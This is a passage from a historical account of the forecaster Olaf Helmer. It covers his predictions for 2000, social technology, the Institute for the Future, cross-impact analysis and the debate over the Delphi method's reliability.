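Gordon and Helmer also asked how far the odds of a world war would fall if governments adopted the measures each expert favoured. The group's median fell by about 70 per cent for the 25-year period, and they concluded that good policy could raise the chance of avoiding a world war before 1984 to 95 per cent. But when they compared each expert's two answers, the typical reduction was only a third, so the 95 per cent figure overstates the experts' confidence in their own remedies.

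One panelist objected that such forecasts can make themselves true or false. If a government hears that experts expect war, it may work harder for peace, and the forecast will then be too high. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecaster can allow for this by finding a value x for which f(x) = x, where f(x) is the probability of the event after a forecast of x is announced. Suppose that the risk of war would be 30 per cent without an announcement, and that each percentage point in the announced forecast prompts efforts that lower the risk by half a point. Then f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, which gives x = 0.2, so a forecast of 20 per cent remains correct after the government reacts to it.

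For self-defeating forecasts, however, this works only if the reaction has no sudden jumps, a condition they did not mention. A government might ignore any forecast risk up to 20 per cent, but respond to a higher forecast with measures that cut the risk from 30 per cent to 5. Any forecast above 20 per cent would then lower the risk to 5 per cent, and any other forecast would leave it at 30, so no forecast could be correct. This case is realistic because governments often act only when a danger seems large enough.

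### Helmer's own forecasts

Helmer set out his own expectations for the year 2000 in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo. Many of the items came from the 1964 panels, but he sorted them by how confident he was. He considered it "virtually certain" that:

- the world would have more than 5 billion people, with growth slowing down;
- people would use automated libraries, automatic translation and portable video telephones;
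- credit cards would have almost eliminated cash;
- there would be a permanent colony on the Moon, and people would almost certainly have landed on Mars.

Helmer thought it very probable that fusion power would be competitive and that highly intelligent machines would collaborate effectively with scientists and engineers. He considered a direct link between brain and computer less probable but still gave it a good chance.

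Helmer was overconfident by the standard of accuracy in his 1958 paper with Rescher, under which nearly everything he called virtually certain should have happened. The population forecasts were right, but nobody has settled on the Moon or visited Mars, and people still used cash every day in 2000. The collaborating machines arrived about a quarter of a century late.

Helmer was more perceptive about how people would work with computers. He thought a "second computer revolution" had begun, in which researchers would communicate directly with the machine, without laborious programming, and watch their ideas take shape as moving images on a screen. He called this the beginning of a true "symbiosis", meaning collaboration rather than a physical connection to the brain. He also expected specialists all over the world to exchange judgements through consoles connected to a central computer, and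 wrote that Delphi was a primitive precursor of that process.

Helmer's concern about intelligent machines was their effect on work. He did not warn, in this paper or in the 1964 report, that the machines might themselves become dangerous. Commenting on the Automation panel's answers, Gordon and Helmer wrote that an automated economy might need only the most capable people to manage it. Earning a living could become a privilege, and society might have to find new purposes for a majority who had become "economically useless". They thought preventing this might take revolutionary measures. By 1967 Helmer was writing about computers almost entirely as a reason for optimism.

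### Social technology and its critics

Much of that optimism concerned what he called "social technology", the title of a book he published in 1966. Helmer used the term for inventing institutions and designing policies that would help a society achieve its aims. Analysts would first survey possible futures, then examine how far each would serve the public interest, and finally look for policies that made the better ones more likely.

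In *The Future of Science* (1967), Helmer proposed applying the techniques of the physical sciences to social and political problems, with the help of computers, Delphi and game theory. That October, in the magazine *Science Journal*, he looked forward to handling such problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". He explained the idea better in his Tokyo paper, where he called the social sciences' attempts to imitate physics relatively futile and advised them to imitate engineering instead. An engineer can build a working bridge from models, tests and experienced judgement without discovering new laws, and Helmer wanted the same approach to social policy.

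Andersson and the German historian Elke Seefried have criticised early forecasters' belief that they could control the future. Andersson places RAND's work among Cold War efforts to master a threatening world, and argues that systems theory and cybernetics gave forecasters an illusion of control. She contrasts them with writers such as Ossip Flechtheim, the political scientist who coined "futurology". He saw the future as a hope for a better world and believed experts should not try to predict it on everyone's behalf.

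Her evidence against Helmer is weaker than it looks. She uses his remark about physics and chemistry to describe the 1964 study, but he made it three years later. She also says that Gordon and Helmer presented the study as a general theory of prediction. In 1964 they wrote that tested methods of long-range forecasting hardly existed, and they did not claim that their predictions were reliable. At most, they hoped that the experts' reasons might one day form the nucleus of a theory. Helmer also believed that there were many possible futures, none of them inevitable, and that planning could change their probabilities. He described this control as "merely marginal", but added that small adjustments could still decide whether large numbers of people lived in misery or contentment.

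The criticism is stronger when applied to who chooses the futures. Half the respondents in the 1964 study were from RAND, and the organisers used their discretion to choose 17 of the 39 disputed scientific breakthroughs to pursue. Helmer insisted that analysts should not prejudge political questions and that their work should make democratic decisions more rational. But the public never gets to consider a possible future if nobody on the panel proposes it or the organisers drop it.

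Helmer hoped that a new theory of organisations, an extension of game theory, would make it possible to treat a nation as a group of people with partly conflicting goals and to study its preferences rationally. He had put a similar question to Arrow in the late 1940s, so he was unusually well placed to see that Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of futures as much as to any others. He did not mention the theorem in the Tokyo paper. Social technology could still show what a policy would cost or whom it would harm, but faster computers and better forecasts cannot remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions, so someone would still have to decide whose preferences should give way.

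## The Institute for the Future and the university years, 1968–2011

While writing about social technology, Helmer was also planning an organisation to practise it. In May 1966 he and several colleagues issued a "Prospectus for an Institute for the Future". They wanted the institute to follow the same programme for the United States and the world, asking which futures were desirable as well as which were possible.

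Asking whether a development was desirable went beyond the work of Helmer's RAND panels, which had mostly estimated when things would happen. One of his own predictions shows why the question matters. In 1966 he told *Time* magazine that by 2000 anyone with a grouchy husband or wife would be able to buy anti-grouch pills at the drugstore and "slip them into the coffee", according to his Los Angeles Times obituary. Chemists could use their expertise to estimate when such a pill might go on sale, but not to decide whether people should be free to drug their spouses.

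Helmer left RAND in 1968. Wagner (2011) writes in *Olaf Helmer, Futures Pioneer* that Helmer thought it important to use Delphi for the public good as well as for military strategy. That was probably one of his reasons for leaving, but RAND was moving into civilian work too. Andersson (2018) describes in *The Future of the World* how RAND turned to urban and social policy from the mid-1960s and opened an office in New York. An institute of his own could work on the future full time and teach forecasting to decision-makers. Its brochure called for efforts to "lead the course of events, rather than be led by them".

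### The Institute in Middletown

The Institute for the Future opened in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1968, with help from a Ford Foundation grant. Helmer founded it with Gordon, Paul Baran, Arnold Kramish and Frank Davidson. Baran and Kramish came from RAND. Baran was an engineer whose design for a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack anticipated the internet, and Kramish was a physicist who specialised in nuclear policy. Davidson, a lawyer who had campaigned for a tunnel under the English Channel, led the Institute for its first two years. Its trustees included the sociologist Daniel Bell, the writer Alvin Toffler and Edward Quade, Helmer's partner in the RAND study of gaming and developing economies.

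Much of the early money came from companies. The Institute for the Future's list of publications begins with four reports on the future of employee benefits that Gordon wrote for the chemical company DuPont. AT&T later paid for a forecast of the telephone industry, and Chase Manhattan paid for one on relations between business and society. Public bodies and foundations also sponsored research, but because the institute depended on contracts, it could not choose its subjects as freely as the prospectus had implied.

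The main early project for a public client was a set of studies for the Connecticut Research Commission. Gordon and Robert Ament forecast scientific developments and their consequences for society. Helmer and Raul de Brigard wrote a companion report, *Some Potential Societal Developments: 1970–2000*. Other colleagues examined the issues facing the state and designed a game for testing state policies. Social change is harder to put into a questionnaire than a technical advance. Anyone can check whether there is a base on the Moon, but experts who agree that family life will change may have different changes in mind.

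Andersson writes that the Institute's first big study forecast the future values of the people of Middletown, Connecticut. The reports dealt with the whole state, so she seems to have confused the subject of the study with the Institute's address. Her more serious point is that experienced forecasters acted out those values and no Connecticut residents took part. RAND had used the same method in Pittsburgh in 1966, when forecasters played housewives, teenagers, the cultural elite and the poor. One defence is that a survey would have recorded only what people valued at the time, while the role-players could imagine how values might change. But a forecaster who plays a poor person relies on his own ideas about the poor, and the organisers could have asked some poor people whether those ideas were right.

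The Institute gained a good reputation for its methods but struggled to establish itself. Helmer took over from Davidson in 1970, and the headquarters moved to Menlo Park, California. The engineer Roy Amara replaced Helmer the following year, and Helmer ran the Middletown office until he left in 1973. Gordon also left, to start a consulting firm, and later helped to create the Millennium Project, a network of futurists. The Institute still exists, with headquarters now in Palo Alto, though Andersson calls the Millennium Project its successor.

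In his last years at the Institute, Helmer worked on a public use for forecasting. He proposed a report on the nation's future, similar to the president's annual State of the Union report to Congress, that would systematically set out "the major options available to our society" and what the country might do about them. The Russell Sage Foundation sponsored the work, which led to *On the Future State of the Union* (1972). This was a sensible way to inform political choices without making them, although whoever drafted the list of options would have had considerable influence. The Institute did not pursue the idea for long. In 1978 it began a Ten-Year Forecast for paying clients, which became its main regular publication.

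Another of Helmer's ideas was more successful. He had proposed D-net, a computer network through which experts could answer a Delphi questionnaire at once instead of waiting weeks for the post. Under Amara, Jacques Vallee and his colleagues at the Institute built FORUM, which let people in different places confer through linked computers. The US Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation funded it. People used FORUM for general discussion as well as for polling experts, and it was closer to later online conferencing than to the questionnaires of 1951.

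### From a board game to cross-impact analysis

The 1964 panels had judged each event separately, although one event often makes another more or less likely. Gordon and Helmer addressed this problem with cross-impact analysis, which adjusts the probability of each forecast event according to which other events occur. The method began as a game called *Future*, which Helmer, Gordon and Hans Goldschmidt designed for Kaiser Aluminum to mark the company's twentieth anniversary. Kaiser gave the game to its managers for Christmas.

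The Computer History Museum has a copy of the game with sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and play money in notes of one and five billion "future dollars". Each event had a probability, and players rolled the die to determine whether it happened. If it did, the probabilities of later events changed.

Andersson dates the game to 1966 in one place and 1969 in another. The earlier date is right. The museum's copy came with a *New York Times* article of 22 October 1966, and two days later the game designer Sid Sackson noted in his diary that he had telephoned Kaiser to ask about the game (Sackson 1966). Helmer and Gordon therefore designed it before the Institute opened, though Andersson lists it among the Institute's products.

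For example, suppose experts see a 20 per cent chance of a revolution that cuts off a major source of aluminium ore, and a 30 per cent chance that manufacturers will switch from aluminium to plastics. They also think a revolution would raise the chance of a switch to 70 per cent. Using the method, they would calculate the probability of both events as 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. An aluminium company that treated the events as independent would calculate 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, and would underestimate the risk of losing its supplies and its customers together.

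With dozens of events, the calculation needs a computer. Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1968. The computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events and repeats this until it has decided every event. It then starts again from the original probabilities. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its revised probability.

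In the aluminium example, the revolution comes up first in half the runs. The switch to plastics then has an average chance of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38 per cent. In the other half, the switch comes up first and keeps its original 30 per cent. Its revised probability is the average of the two, 34 per cent.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the experts meant by 30 per cent. The method requires them to judge each event in isolation, but an expert who knows that a mining country is unstable has probably already allowed for a revolution. If so, 30 per cent is the average over the cases with and without a revolution, and the chance of a switch without one must be 20 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. The overall figure should stay at 30 per cent, and the computer's 34 per cent is too high because it counts the revolution twice.

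Dalkey avoided this by using conditional probabilities, which must be consistent with one another, and by working out what to do when the experts' estimates are not. If the experts give one event a 50 per cent chance and say that it would raise a second event's chance to 80 per cent, the second must have an overall chance of at least 40 per cent. An estimate of 30 per cent would contradict the other two figures, and one of the three would have to change.

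Conditional probabilities have a drawback for planners, however, because they do not separate causes from signs. In the aluminium example, news that manufacturers have switched to plastics raises the probability of a revolution from 20 per cent to 0.14 ÷ 0.30, or about 47 per cent, although the manufacturers' choice of material would neither cause nor prevent one. In "Problems in Futures Research" (*Futures*, 1977), Helmer wrote about a causal form of cross-impact analysis, which suited his purpose better because he wanted to know how a policy would change the future as well as what one event would indicate about another.

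All of these versions still depend on guesswork. Ten events require 90 judgements about how one affects another, and forty events require 1,560. Few experts have good grounds for so many judgements, and the computer's precise results can hide how weak some of those judgements are. Intelligence analysts in the United States later adopted a simpler form of the method, in which they may mark each effect with only a plus or a minus. This doesn't give them revised probabilities, but they can still see which events influence many others.

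### Sackman's critique and the replies

In 1974 RAND published Harold Sackman's attack on Delphi, the method Helmer had helped to create there. Sackman had examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted companies and governments to stop using it until experiments had established its value, except perhaps as an informal way to stimulate ideas. He acknowledged that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

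Sackman began by judging Delphi against the professional standards for psychological tests and opinion questionnaires. Under these standards, researchers should test their questions in advance, define the population they are studying, draw a proper sample from it and report the margin of error. Delphi organisers usually did none of this. Helmer replied in his 1977 paper that Delphi was not an opinion poll, because its organisers were helping a chosen group to communicate rather than trying to discover what experts in general believed.

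Helmer was right about sampling. If only five people understand a new type of reactor, a random sample of physicists would be a poor substitute for them. But his reply does not justify using badly tested questions or explain how the organisers should identify the right five people.

Sackman also found that Delphi organisers had no consistent definition of an expert, and that in many cases experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers. He suspected that readers trusted the results because of a "halo" around the word "expert". In 1958 Helmer and Rescher had required experts to have a record of successful prediction. That requirement would have met much of Sackman's objection, but Delphi organisers rarely applied it.

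Sackman also held that feedback produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The 1964 study gives him some support, since Gordon and Helmer had admitted that their feedback put social pressure on the panel. He also complained of vague questions and snap judgements on complex issues, and thought that anonymity let experts avoid responsibility for what they said. An expert who will never have to defend an answer in public may take less care over it, but is also freer to change it.

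Some of Delphi's defenders accepted the complaints about poor work. Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies were bad, but that critics should not confuse the method with its applications. In the same year Linstone and Turoff called Delphi more of an art than a science in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, a collection with a foreword by Helmer. The book ends with a list of eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. Blaming poor applications rather than the method is a reasonable defence as long as the organisers of good studies can show that theirs are more accurate than the bad ones.

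Sackman's most important objection was that they could not show this. He argued that the accuracy of Delphi would remain suspect until researchers compared its answers with independently verifiable facts. Dalkey had done so with almanac questions, but his participants were students. Joseph Coates, another defender, answered that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to find wise judgements on questions that no existing theory can settle. A Delphi study may well help a group understand a problem better, but a client who pays for a forecast needs some reason to believe the predicted date.

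Later experiments gave Delphi more support than Sackman expected. In 16 studies that compared Delphi groups with the pooled answers of people who had not interacted, the Delphi groups did better in 12, worse in two and equally well in two. In eight comparisons with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five, worse in one and equally well in two. There was no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured group methods, and the laboratory versions differed from the original in important ways, including the participants' expertise. It was fair to call Delphi "unvalidated" in 1974, but advice to abandon it would now be too strong, at least for questions whose answers people can check fairly soon. Sackman's objection still applies to forecasts thirty years ahead.

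Sackman's alternative was also weaker than his criticism. He recommended rigorous questionnaires designed by trained social scientists, but did not compare Delphi with scenarios, gaming or any other forecasting method. A well-designed questionnaire can accurately measure what people believe about the future, but they may all be wrong. Barry Boehm, the RAND computer scientist who had prompted Sackman's study, did not give up on Delphi either. He later promoted "Wideband Delphi", in which experts estimate the cost of software anonymously but meet to discuss their estimates between rounds.

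### Los Angeles, Vienna and the last years

By the time Sackman's report appeared, Helmer was back in California. In 1973 he helped set up the Center for Futures Research at the University of Southern California, in a joint effort with its business school, and he held a chair in "futuristics" there. Andersson writes that he became a professor at UCLA in 1967, but he was still at RAND then and left the next year for Middletown, so she may have confused the two Los Angeles universities.

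At the Center, Helmer worked on a project that combined computers, existing data and new research to forecast a broad range of social and economic events. Selwyn Enzer, who had worked on cross-impact analysis at the Institute, continued the work at the university. In 1980 he published Interax, a simulation in which people could respond to events as the computer generated them. Players of *Future* had also been able to change their plans when something unexpected happened, but the early computer programs had left this out. Helmer left the university in 1977 according to the Los Angeles Times, or in 1976 according to other accounts.

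He then worked on a model of the world economy linked to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had set up near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from East and West could study common problems. Earlier, Helmer had spent part of his career at RAND working out how the Soviet Union might attack American industry.

Helmer and L. Blencke described the model in *GEM: An Interactive Simulation Model of the Global Economy* (1979). In an interactive simulation, people make some of the decisions and the computer calculates the consequences, much as experts had played decision-makers in Helmer's games at RAND. This avoids having to write equations for how every government will behave. But as in those games, the result of a single run depends on who is playing.

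His book *Looking Forward* (1983), a guide to futures research, came out as the field was losing momentum. In *The American futures studies movement (1965-1975)*, Tolon attributes the slowdown partly to critics who found futurists' methods unsound and their outlook deterministic, wishful or simplistic. Helmer had always insisted that many futures were possible, so the charge of determinism does not fit him. The charge of wishful thinking is fairer, at least for his 1967 hopes of what social technology could achieve.

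Helmer kept writing into his eighties. In "The Futurist's Social Responsibility" (1984), he turned from forecasting methods to the duties of forecasters. He returned to the subject of nuclear weapons in "Nuclear Sanity, Anyone?" (1992), four decades after the first Delphi experiment.

Helmer died of natural causes in Washington State on 14 April 2011, aged 100. The Los Angeles Times, citing his family, says he died in Anacortes, while Wagner says Oak Harbor, about twenty miles away.
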